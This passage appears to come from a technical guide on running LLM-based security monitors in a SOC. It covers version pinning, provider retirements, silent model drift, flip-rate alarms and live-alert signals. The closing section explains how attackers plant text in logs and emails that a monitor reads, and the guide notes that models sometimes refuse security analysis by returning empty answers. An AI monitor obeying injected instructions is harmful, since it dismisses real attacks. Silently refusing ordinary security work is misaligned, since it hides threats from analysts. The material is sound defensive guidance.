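The monitor searches the index to find relevant reference documents. An index often depends on an embedding model, which converts text into numbers so that software can compare meanings, and this second model also needs pinning. In March 2026, Google Cloud listed its embedding model text-embedding-005 for retirement on 1 April 2027. A team that uses it will have to rebuild its index with another model, and the same search may then return different documents.

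The fallback field matters because some software switches to another model when a request fails. The fallback model needs its own record and tests, or an outage will put an untested monitor into service.

A record is useful only if the operator also keeps the files it refers to. Recording "Email parser 3.2" doesn't help if nobody can install that version anymore. For text files such as prompts and schemas, the operator can also record a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If someone edits the file without changing its version number, its hash will no longer match the recorded one.

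Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend keeping prompts under version control and retesting them whenever the model changes. Their paper is practical advice from staff at Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, rather than an experiment, but Litvak's phishing tests support retesting. The operator should also keep its own copy of each prompt. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that on 30 November it would shut down its service for storing reusable prompts, and it told customers to move the text into their own code (OpenAI, *Deprecations*).

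Decoding settings such as temperature control how the model turns its calculations into text. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to set the temperature explicitly, because defaults differ between models and can change. Some APIs no longer allow this. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings from the API version of 21 October 2026, and a request that includes any of them returns an error. Earlier API versions also reject non-default values for Claude models from 4.7 on. The record should therefore include the API version and state "not accepted" where a setting no longer exists. A team that relied on a temperature of zero to limit run-to-run variation needs to measure that variation again.

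### Attach the record's number to every verdict

Every stored verdict should include the number of the configuration record in effect when the monitor produced it. Without that number, an analyst who finds a missed attack six weeks later has to guess which prompt and parser the monitor was using when it missed the attack.

To replay the case, the analyst also needs the original evidence, the exact text the model received, the results of every tool call and the model's full answer. Tool results need to be saved because the same call can return a different result later. An antivirus service might report no detections for a new domain on Monday and 17 on Friday, so repeating the lookup on Friday would give the model evidence it did not have on Monday.

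Suppose the monitor dismissed a phishing email under record 41, although it had flagged a nearly identical one under record 38. The two records differ in the system prompt, the email parser and the output schema. The analyst first reruns the missed email several times under each record. If record 38 reliably catches it and record 41 reliably misses it, the analyst can try all eight combinations of the old and new components, which takes 40 runs at five runs each. Changing only one component at a time would take fewer runs, but it could miss a fault that appears only when two changes are combined, as happened with two of Litvak's instructions.

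Saving all this text takes little space. A SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, at about 5,000 tokens per alert and four characters per token, would store roughly 200 megabytes a day, or 73 gigabytes a year before compression. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the saved text will include employees' mail. The operator needs to restrict access and set a deletion date, after which a full replay is no longer possible.

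### Aliases and snapshots

A model snapshot is a version with a fixed identifier. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer version. If a monitor calls its model by an alias, the model can change without any edit to the operator's code or prompt.

Many developers use aliases anyway. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues built a program that searches Python code for nine "code smells" in the use of LLMs, which are coding habits that make software less reliable without being outright bugs. They ran it on 692 open-source projects and found calls without a pinned model version in 381 of them (55%), more than for any other habit. In a sample of files that people had labeled, 84 of the program's 97 warnings about missing pins were correct, and it missed 14 of the 98 real cases.

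The fault is evidently common, but 55% is not an estimate for security monitors, because the sample covers all kinds of software. A project counted if it had even one unpinned call. The program also examines each file separately, so it can misjudge a project that sets the model's version in a different file from the call. An earlier version of the study, *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025), found the fault in 36% of 200 projects. The difference doesn't show that the habit is spreading, because the researchers changed both the sample and the program between versions.

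Chenail-Larcher and colleagues suggest sending all requests through one central component that accepts only pinned identifiers, and rejecting aliases automatically when developers submit new code. This check needs an explicit list of approved identifiers, because a model's name often doesn't reveal whether it is an alias:

- `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias. For Claude models before version 4.6, the snapshot's name includes a date, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`.
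- `claude-sonnet-4-6` looks the same but is a snapshot. From version 4.6 on, names without a date refer to one fixed version, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*.
- `gemini-2.5-pro` appeared in Google Cloud's documentation both as a stable version and as the alias that points to it.

A rule that requires a date in the model identifier would wrongly reject Anthropic's newer snapshots. A team that must use an alias for a while can send Anthropic a request that returns the model's identifier. The team has to save that identifier at the time of each verdict, because the same request may return a different one later.

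A monitor pinned to a model snapshot can still drift, so the operator still has to watch it. Anthropic promises not to change a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) under an existing identifier. But it can change the software around the model, including safety classifiers, and this occasionally alters behaviour slightly.

### What the providers promise

The four large providers differ in how much warning they give before withdrawing a model and in what happens to a monitor that still uses it. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic date from November and December 2026, and those for Google and Microsoft date from spring 2026.

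| Provider | Fixed version | What can move to a newer version | Notice before retirement | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated snapshot | Short names, such as `gpt-4o` | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, possibly 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | Every full model identifier | Undated names of models before 4.6 | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Requests fail |
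| Google Cloud | Stable version | Auto-updated aliases | Usually a retirement date at release; new access ends a month before it | Requests typically fail |
| Microsoft | Model version | Some deployments, by automatic upgrade | Varies; some models have a retirement date but no earlier deprecation period | Depends on the deployment |

OpenAI allows itself to give less notice when safety or compliance requires it. On 14 October 2026, it notified users of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the small versions of both that it would shut them down on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, half the six-month minimum for generally available models, and the published schedule does not include a reason. A user on the OpenAI community forum complained about a shutdown "without required notice". Operators would be unwise to rely on having the full six months to migrate.

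The notice period is even less certain for OpenAI's models for security work. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire gpt-5.5-cyber-preview on 1 February 2027, which gave users 88 days. It recommends replacing it with the most capable cyber model available to each customer, so two customers may have to move to different models. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists access for approved defenders under names such as `daybreak-blue-latest`. A name that ends in "latest" should count as an alias unless the provider confirms otherwise.

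Anthropic gave 60 to 62 days' notice, close to the minimum, for each model retirement date it announced between December 2025 and November 2026. It emails warnings to customers who use the model through its own API. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude on Bedrock, and Google does the same for the version it manages, so a team that uses either has to check that platform's schedule.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and sets its own retirement dates. This creates a different risk, because Microsoft upgrades some deployments automatically. According to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a service that tracks such announcements, Microsoft began automatically upgrading standard GPT-4o deployments on 9 March 2026, ahead of their retirement on 31 March. Other types of deployment had until 1 October. An automatic upgrade keeps the monitor running, but on a model the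 operator may never have tested. A failed request is easier to notice, if the monitor sends a person any alerts it could not judge. Azure customers should find out which of their deployments are upgraded automatically and list them in the record.

Resellers can withdraw a model before its maker does. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* set 1 May as the end date for Claude Opus 4 on its data platform, more than six weeks before Anthropic's date of 15 June. The configuration record should therefore use the end date set by the company that serves the model.

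### Hosted, self-hosted and bought monitors

How much an operator can pin depends mainly on who runs the model.

| | Hosted model through an API | Open-weight model on own machines | Bought product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides when the model changes | The operator, until the provider retires the snapshot | The operator | The vendor |
| What the operator can pin | Snapshot, prompt, schema, thresholds, own tools and parsers | All of these, plus the weights and serving software | Usually its own settings and added instructions |
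| What others can still change | The provider's filters and serving software | Outside services that the tools call | The model, built-in prompt, tools and parsers |
| How long an old version remains usable | Until retirement | As long as the operator can maintain it | As long as the vendor offers it |

With a hosted model, the operator can pin most of what shapes a verdict but cannot keep a snapshot past its retirement date, although OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that extends access to a retired model. Software can check for upcoming retirements in OpenAI's list of models, which includes a shutdown date for each model scheduled to retire. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model, which helps them find old scripts that still call a deprecated version.

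**With an open-weight model**, the operator can download the weights and keep them indefinitely. Snowflake withdrew OpenAI's gpt-oss models from its platform on the same day as Claude Opus 4, but this did not affect downloaded copies such as the university SOC's.

Recording a downloaded model's name is not enough to pin it, because names on download services such as Ollama and Hugging Face can also move to newer versions. After testing the model, the operator computes a hash of every weight file, stores the hashes in the record and checks the files against them each time the server starts. A mismatch means the files differ from the tested ones, whether through a download error, a well-meant update or tampering.

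The same weights can still give different verdicts if the serving software changes. That software converts messages into the model's input format, applies the decoding settings and may compress the weights to save memory. The record should therefore include the software version, the input format, the compression method and the type of processor. Small rounding differences between processors can change a borderline verdict.

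Self-hosting also makes the operator responsible for security updates. Leaving the serving software unpatched to keep earlier test results valid would make the monitor easier to attack. The operator should install the patch, give the configuration a new record number and rerun the tests.

**With a bought product**, the vendor chooses the model and can replace it at shorter notice than an API customer would get. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. It left the API unchanged, and API customers could keep using GPT-4o for most of the year. OpenAI also let some business customers keep GPT-4o in custom assistants until 3 April. ChatGPT isn't a security monitor, but the example shows that a vendor can delay a change for customers who need more time.

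A buyer can ask the vendor for four things, preferably in the contract:

- **Version disclosure.** The buyer needs the model's exact version with every verdict, along with version numbers for the built-in prompt, tools and parsers. A version number for the whole product may not be enough if the product chooses among several models, as Microsoft's security platform does, because two alerts on the same day might go to different ones.
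- **Notice of changes.** The vendor's own supplier limits how much it can promise. If the supplier gives 60 days and the vendor spends 30 of them on its own tests, the customer has 30 left. DigitalOcean, which resells models from several companies, reserves the right to adjust its notice periods to those companies' schedules.
- **The right to test first.** DigitalOcean lets customers try a replacement model before they switch. For a security monitor, the buyer should be able to run its own labelled cases through the complete new version of the product, because a test of the model alone would miss changes to the vendor's prompt or parsers.
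- **Delayed adoption.** The buyer should be able to stay on the old version for a fixed period if the new one misses attacks that the old one caught. The contract should also state what happens if the model's maker withdraws it early for safety reasons.

Buyers also need to know who has to act when a model retires. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make told customers of its automation service that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date unless they selected another model themselves. A SOC that ran its triage on such a workflow and didn't switch models would have stopped getting verdicts. If a vendor agrees to none of the four requests, the buyer can still record the date and the product version it sees, but it can't replay a missed attack under the old configuration.

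### What pinning costs

A pinned monitor doesn't benefit from later improvements to its model, so the operator keeps missing any attacks that only a newer version would recognise until it has tested and adopted that version. Pinning is therefore useful only if the operator also looks regularly for better alternatives and compares them with the pinned version.

An operator should expect to replace a hosted model about once a year, because providers retire old models. The Claude models that Anthropic retired in 2026 lasted 12 to 25 months, counting from the dates in their names. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months.

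A 60-day notice period leaves only 11 days to adapt the prompt to the new model if testing takes three weeks and a trial on live alerts takes four. The recommended replacement can also change during that period. In August 2026, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to users of GPT-5, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. An operator can gain time by testing possible successors before the provider announces a retirement date.

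Once a provider retires a hosted model, the operator can no longer rerun old cases on it. Retirements also affect published research. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in Litvak's phishing tests, on 30 November 2026. GPT-4o-mini, from the same tests, and GPT-4.1, which Tsegai and colleagues used, are due to be retired in January. Before its own model is retired, the operator should run its labelled cases one last time and save the complete answers. It can then compare them case by case with the successor's answers, though they can't show how the old model would have judged a new attack.

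### Keep threat intelligence current

Threat intelligence is information about current attacks, such as malicious domains, file hashes and vulnerabilities that attackers are using. It must stay up to date, because a monitor using last month's list of malicious domains would miss attacks from newer ones, however well its operator had tested the rest of the configuration.

The operator can give this data a separate version number and store both numbers with each verdict, for example "record 41, intelligence 2026-12-03 09:00". The intelligence number can then change every hour while record 41 stays the same. An on-call rota and a list of the company's devices also belong with this continuously updated data, because an out-of-date copy would mislead the monitor.

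The second number helps the analyst explain misses. Suppose the monitor dismissed an email at 9:00 and the intelligence provider added its domain to the list at 14:00. The analyst replays the email with both versions of the list. If the monitor flags the email only with the later version, the new entry changed the verdict, and faster intelligence might have prevented the miss. If the domain had already been on the 9:00 list, the analyst would need to look for a fault in the lookup tool, the prompt or the model.

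Some updates that arrive as data can act as instructions. For example, an instruction in a text update to disregard a certain kind of login changes how the monitor weighs the evidence, much as an edit to the system prompt would, while a new domain in a fixed field only adds a fact. The operator can limit automatic updates to structured fields such as domain, date and source, and put any guidance on interpreting them in the configuration record.

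Lists of trusted senders and harmless activity need similar care, because one wrong entry can make the monitor dismiss every attack that matches it. A new entry on these lists should wait for a review and get a new record number, even if it arrives in the same feed as new malicious domains. Those domains can go live immediately, since a mistake there will usually cause only false alarms.

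## Watch for model changes that pinning does not stop

A pinned monitor can still come to judge the same evidence differently. The provider may alter the software around the model, or a hosting company may put another model behind the same name. The operator also has to change models when the provider retires the pinned one. The operator can test for an announced change in advance but can detect a silent one only from the monitor's behaviour. This requires knowing how much that behaviour varies when nothing has changed.

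### What a different model does to detection

A new model may flag items more or less readily than the old one. In Litvak's phishing tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked far more legitimate mail than Gemini 2.5 Flash under the same prompt. A new model may also read instructions more literally. If the prompt asks for "confirmed attacks", it might leave out a strong suspicion that the old model might have reported.

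The output format can change too. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) tested seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, on 25 programming prompts, running each prompt three to five times. The models handled database and login code consistently but differed more on JSON. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra fields. In a security monitor, such a wrapper could stop the parser from finding a correct verdict.

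Three of the models returned empty JSON because of security concerns, while Haiku 3.5 filled it in. Empty JSON of this kind is a refusal in a valid format. If the monitor's software raises an alert only when it finds the label "malicious", it will treat the item as harmless. The operator should count empty answers as refusals and send them to a person.

Refusals can also become more common on a pinned model, because the provider can tighten its safety filters without changing the model's identifier. OpenAI gives approved defenders access to separate models for security work, which suggests that its general models refuse some of that work. The refusal rate depends on the evidence the monitor is asked to analyze, so the operator has to measure it on its own malicious samples, and again for each new model.

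In the best-known measurement of a change between versions, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the study openly compared different versions, so it is not evidence of a silent change. This contradicts Chishti and colleagues, who say the drop happened without a version change.

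The fall also overstates how much worse the code became. Critics replied that part of the fall came from formatting around the code, which stopped otherwise sound code from running. A monitor can also fail because of formatting around its answer, and the operator can then repair the parser instead of replacing the model.

Later work looked at how updates affect individual cases. Chishti and colleagues report that Ma, Yang and Kästner showed that silent updates often made existing prompts perform worse, and that Ma, Yang and Kästner recommended regression testing. Apple's MUSCLE paper found that an update can raise the average score and still cause negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

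### Faults in the serving system

Faults on the provider's servers can degrade a model's output even if its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which overlapped in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Period on Anthropic's own platform | Effect | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to 16 September | Worse answers | Sonnet 4 |
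| Servers had a wrong configuration | 25 August to 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors in code | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 |
| New code exposed a compiler bug | Late August to 12 September | The most probable token sometimes disappeared | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

The third fault would be the hardest for a SOC to notice. If the software dropped "malicious" when it was the most probable verdict, the model would choose another word, and the answer would still look normal. The bug also depended on unrelated conditions, such as which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

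The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August then sent more traffic to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, two days later, the fault affected 16%. The share of requests affected peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud, so an operator has to test the monitor through the platform it uses. The routing was also "sticky": once a customer's request had reached a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go to the same one.

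Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports apart from ordinary variation in feedback. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in its status report, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the root causes. It published the full explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began. A SOC that relied on the provider's notices would have learned of the problem weeks after it began.

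Another incident followed in spring 2026, this time in products built on the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in Claude Code, the Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and Cowork:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to make answers faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
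- On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction that limited the length of answers. A wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The API was unaffected, so a monitor that called the model directly would have been safe, but one built on the Agent SDK might not have been. The operator can guard against the first kind of change by setting the reasoning effort explicitly and adding both that setting and the version of any agent toolkit to the configuration record. The second kind would matter most to an agent that waits for an analyst's reply mid-investigation, because it could lose the reasoning behind its earlier queries.

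### How often hosted models change without notice

Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly queries to 189 endpoints, which are addresses where a particular provider serves a particular model. Over more than four months in total, they found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year.

Thirty-four of the 37 changes affected models with published weights. The researchers found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but found one in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. An open-weight model on a SOC's own machines stays the same until the SOC changes it, but the same model rented from a hosting company may change without the SOC doing anything.

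Most of these changes are unconfirmed. The researchers contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius, said that it makes changes regularly. The detection threshold was strict, so the study may well have missed smaller changes.

The method uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token of output and recorded the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. They then compared the averages from two adjacent windows of 24 samples:

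S = (1/n) × Σ |average log probability of token i in window 1 − its average in window 2|

Here n is the number of different tokens that appeared. The researchers reported a change only if S exceeded 1 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 means the tokens' probabilities typically differed by a factor of about 2.7.

Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. Several of the same researchers therefore developed a second method that needs only the output. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for "border inputs", prompts on which two or more tokens tie for the most probable answer. The reason these prompts are so sensitive lies in how a model turns its score z for each token into a probability:

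P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Two tokens with equal scores are equally likely at any temperature. If a small change to the model moves their scores 0.01 apart, the higher-scoring token's probability rises to only 50.25% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001. At a very low temperature, the model change therefore shifts the output from an even mix of two answers to nearly always the same one.

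To find border inputs, the researchers sent many very short prompts three times each and kept those that gave more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They then stored 50 answers to each chosen prompt and compared three new answers with them at every check. If a prompt's answers are split evenly between two options, an unchanged model will still give the same answer three times in a row in a quarter of cases, so the method combines five prompts.

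Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days showed lasting changes on eight. One change matches an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A customer who did not read the changelog would have used a different model under the old name.

The two studies also tested the methods on small models that the researchers had deliberately altered. The table reports AUC, the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The costs are for a year of hourly checks at the GPT-4.1 prices the researchers assumed.

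| Method | What it needs | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | An API that returns them | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | Low temperature and a visible first token | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Comparing samples of output at temperature zero | Output text | 0.88 | $67 |
| 100 algebra questions | Output text | 0.878 | $332 |

The first and last rows come from the earlier study and the other two from the later one. The studies used different sets of models, so small differences in AUC mean little, but the differences in cost are large enough to matter. None of the altered models had more than 9 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how well the figures apply to the largest commercial models. Border inputs won't work as designed on Anthropic's newest API version, which no longer accepts a temperature setting.

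These methods detect that something changed, but not whether the monitor now misses more attacks. The more sensitive ones can detect a single step of additional training, which may not alter any verdict. *You've Changed* (2025), which detects changes from generated text, claims only that a detected change gives developers a starting point when an application misbehaves. A SOC can run such a detector at low cost and test the monitor on its own labelled cases when the detector finds a change.

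### Why the same request can give different verdicts

At temperatures above zero, the software is designed to pick each token at random, weighted by its probability. At temperature zero, it should always pick the most probable token, but in practice its answers still vary.

Computers round numbers after each calculation, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100 because each sum rounds down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can affect the order of the calculations. The batch size varies with the load on the server, and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identifies this variation as the main reason identical requests can get different outputs (quoted in Willison, 2025). Chauvin and colleagues note that requests may also reach different types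 of processor.

Rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change the answer, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. Each token influences the ones after it, so one different word early in the model's reasoning can lead to a different verdict. Verdicts on borderline alerts are therefore likely to vary most.

An operator that runs its own model can remove this cause. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of SGLang, a program for serving LLMs, that gives the same result whatever the batch size. This mode slows the model by 34.35% on average, compared with 61.5% for the version by Thinking Machines Lab. If that is too slow for live alerts, a SOC could run its test cases on a separate server in this mode. Any changed verdict there would point to a change in the weights, the prompt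 or the software. However, these tests would not reveal a fault in the live server.

An agent's verdicts can also vary because its tools return different results. To measure the model's own variation, the operator has to replay stored tool results.

### Tell random variation, model drift and input drift apart

Model drift is a change over time in how the model behind the monitor behaves on the same input. Input drift is a change in the evidence itself, including new methods of attack. Either can lower recall, and random variation can make it look lower on any given day. The operator can separate them by controlling what differs between two tests:

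| Cases | Configuration | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same record, repeated within the hour | Run-to-run variation |
| Same | Same record, weeks later | A silent change, if the difference exceeds run-to-run variation |
| Same | New model, everything else the same | The effect of the new model |
| New | Same record, with stable results on the old cases | Input drift |

A result from Chishti and colleagues shows how easily the first two rows can be confused. Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed all their tests one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change to the provider's infrastructure. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, through a web interface that doesn't fix the settings, so chance explains the result equally well. Many runs on each day would have distinguished the two explanations.

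Suppose a SOC changes its model while attackers are also changing their methods. It tests both models on attacks from the time of the last release and on attacks from the past month:

| Recall | Older attacks | Recent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 92% | 78% |
| New model | 90% | 81% |

The new model is better than the old one on recent attacks, and going back would lower recall by three points. A team that compared only last year's 92% with this month's 81% would miss this and blame the new model for the 11-point fall. The new model's two-point loss on older attacks is still worth checking case by case.

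Input drift can strongly affect phishing detection. In the 2026 revision of *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues tested ten phishing detectors, mostly classifiers and spam filters. In one experiment, they changed the LLM that wrote the phishing but kept the prompts and procedure fixed, and detection rates changed significantly for every detector they evaluated. The SecureNet detector caught 7.4% of the phishing messages written by a DeepSeek model, while a detector based on XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, caught 87.8%.

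The second figure makes XGBoost look much better than it was. The researchers also report the correlation between verdicts and true labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On this material, it was 0.196 for SecureNet and 0.197 for XGBoost. XGBoost must have flagged a lot of legitimate mail to have such high recall and such a low correlation.

Rewriting had a similar effect. Chen and colleagues rewrote the same 1,600 phishing messages using three methods. SecureNet's correlation was 0.74 when the method mainly replaced words with synonyms, but 0.46 when an LLM rewrote the text more freely. Messages that detectors missed after the free rewriting contained fewer explicit demands to log in or submit information, though the researchers did not show that this caused the misses.

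LLM monitors may react differently from these detectors, but an operator should not assume that recall measured on phishing written by one model applies to phishing written by another. This also limits Litvak's results, because a single Gemini model wrote all the phishing texts. New test cases should come from several models and from recent real attacks, and the operator should record the source of each case where it is known.

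### The flip rate

The flip rate D is the probability that two versions give different outcomes on the same input:

D = P(outcome of version 1 on x ≠ outcome of version 2 on x)

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual paper on deploying LLMs, proposes this measure for outcomes such as answering, abstaining or escalating to a person. In a security monitor, the outcomes are the permitted verdicts plus "refused" and "unreadable". The operator estimates D by running the same set of cases on both versions and dividing the number of changed outcomes by the number of cases.

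D detects changes that may not show up in average recall because gains and losses cancel out. Abbas and colleagues stress that a flip is not necessarily an error, since the new outcome may be correct. D also misses cases where the summary becomes misleading but the verdict stays the same.

Even two runs of an unchanged monitor have a flip rate above zero. If the monitor flags a case with probability p each time, two independent runs disagree with probability

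2p(1 − p)

If an unchanged monitor flags an attack 70% of the time, two runs on that attack will give different verdicts 42% of the time. The operator can reduce this noise by running each case many times at the start and storing the most common verdict as the baseline. A single later run will then differ from the baseline, or "flip", only 30% of the time. The normal flip rate is the average of these rates over all cases, and only a rate well above it suggests that the monitor has changed.

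### A daily check set and its alarm

A daily check set is a small, fixed set of labelled cases that the operator runs through the live monitor every day. It might contain 100 attacks and 100 harmless items, including both clear and borderline cases. The monitor's verdicts on borderline cases can change after even a small change to the model, but they also vary more by chance. If the monitor suddenly labels a clear attack as benign, that is a stronger warning.

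The test cases must go through the same platform, account and parsers as live alerts, or the check could miss a fault that affects only some servers. For most cases, the operator replays stored tool results and a fixed copy of the threat intelligence, so that only the monitor can change. A few more cases should use the live tools to reveal broken lookups. The operator must also keep all test cases out of the ticket queue and stop the monitor from saving lessons from them.

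Running 200 cases a day at 5,000 tokens each uses a million tokens. At the price Chauvin and colleagues assumed, that costs about $3 a day for input, plus a smaller amount for output if the answers are short. They mention a public project that tested five models several times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. For a SOC, a similar sum is small compared with the cost of an analyst's time.

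Suppose the first few weeks show a normal flip rate of 4% from the baseline. On an ordinary day, the operator should then expect

200 × 0.04 = 8 flips

with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 2.8

Three standard deviations above the average is about 16.3, so the alarm goes off at 17 flips. If nothing has changed, chance alone will produce 17 or more on about 0.3% of days, or roughly once a year.

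This calculation assumes that the cases flip independently, which near-copies may not do. If the set consisted of 40 groups of five near-identical emails, and each group always flipped together, the average would still be eight flips a day, but the standard deviation would rise to about 6.2. The same alarm would then go off by chance on about 7% of days, or about once every two weeks. A busy server could also make many cases flip on the same day. The operator should therefore remove near-copies and check the calculated limit against several weeks of actual counts.

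The alarm detects large changes quickly and small ones slowly. If the flip rate rises to 10%, the count will reach 17 on about four days in five. If the rate rises only to 6%, the count will reach 17 on about one day in ten. A weekly total helps detect smaller changes. It normally averages 56 flips, and an alarm at 78 would detect a rise to 6% in about three weeks out of four. Each day's results should be compared with the original baseline, not the previous day's results, because a slow drift might never produce a large difference between consecutive days.

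Faults that affect only some requests are harder to catch. At the initial rate of Anthropic's routing fault, fewer than two of the 200 cases would have gone to a wrong server. At the peak rate of 16%, about 32 would have. If half of those had changed verdict, the day's total would have been about 23 flips, enough to trigger the alarm. But the peak lasted an hour, so a SOC that ran all its cases at another time would have missed it. Spreading the cases over the day, at about eight an hour, gives a fairer sample of a fault that lasts for days, though it can still miss a short one.

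The total can also hide a serious fault in a small group. If the monitor starts to dismiss all six cases of one kind of phishing, the count rises from 8 to 14 and stays below the limit. So if the monitor labels an attack benign after catching it in every baseline run, that should prompt an immediate recheck, whatever the total.

When an alarm goes off, the operator first reruns the flipped cases five times each. If most return to their usual verdicts, the cause may be chance or a fault that affects only some requests, and another full run of the set may help distinguish the two. If the flips persist, the operator compares the configuration record and file hashes with what is running, then checks the provider's status page and changelog. Running the same cases on another platform that serves the same snapshot can show whether the fault lies with one host. Until the operator finds the cause,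 analysts should review the affected type of alert themselves.

### Signals from live alerts

The check set contains only known cases, so the operator also needs to watch the monitor in daily use. Four signals are useful, though none measures recall directly.

**The refusal rate** can rise after a provider tightens its safety filters, and even a small rise may matter. If a SOC gets 10,000 alerts a day and 20 of them are real attacks, ten extra refusals are only 0.1% of alerts but could include half of the attacks. A person should review the refused alerts as well as the refusal rate.

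**The share of alerts judged benign** reveals large shifts in how readily the monitor flags alerts, but it is nearly useless for detecting missed attacks. Suppose the monitor in that SOC normally flags 19 of the 20 attacks and about 200 harmless alerts. If it flagged only 10 attacks, the share judged benign would rise from 97.8% to 97.9%. The total number of flagged alerts would fall by nine, which is less than the normal day-to-day variation. Tracking the share separately for each type of alert makes a large failure easier to see.

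**Malformed outputs** include missing labels, broken JSON, answers that stop early and stray characters. They can reveal a format change or a serving fault within hours, and might have done so when Claude began inserting Thai characters into English answers. The operator should count them before any automatic repair or retry, because a successful retry would hide the fault.

**Analysts' reversals** are cases where a person overturns the monitor's verdict. More reversals of flagged alerts usually mean more false alarms. To find missed attacks, analysts must also review dismissed alerts, but a random sample will contain few attacks. If the monitor misses 10 of 20 attacks each day and analysts check 100 of that day's roughly 9,800 dismissed alerts, they will find a missed attack about once every ten days. They will find more if they focus on dismissed alerts with low confidence, a new sender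 or a type of evidence for which verdicts on the check set have recently flipped. That sample doesn't represent all dismissed alerts, so the operator should also keep a smaller random sample for estimating recall.

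## Work out how attackers may try to influence the monitor

An attacker can change a verdict without access to the monitor's prompt or model by writing text that the monitor will read. This is prompt injection if the model treats that text as an instruction. To prepare for it, the operator lists every place where an outsider's text enters the monitor and works out the worst result that text could cause at each one.

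### Why the weakness is built in

A monitor has to read what attackers write, because that text is part of the evidence. This is true of logs as well as email. *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by Seymour at the DEF CON 34 security conference, points out that attackers write much of the log content that SOC agents read.

The monitor's software joins the system prompt, the alert and the tool results into a single sequence of tokens. Markers show which part came from the operator, and training makes the model more likely to follow that part, but nothing in the model enforces this. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a survey by Cisco's threat research group Talos, explains that the model receives the analyst's question together with the contents of a file, so it may follow a sentence in the file that looks like an instruction.

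SQL injection is a similar problem in databases, but programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) notes that today's LLMs have no equally dependable boundary between commands and data.

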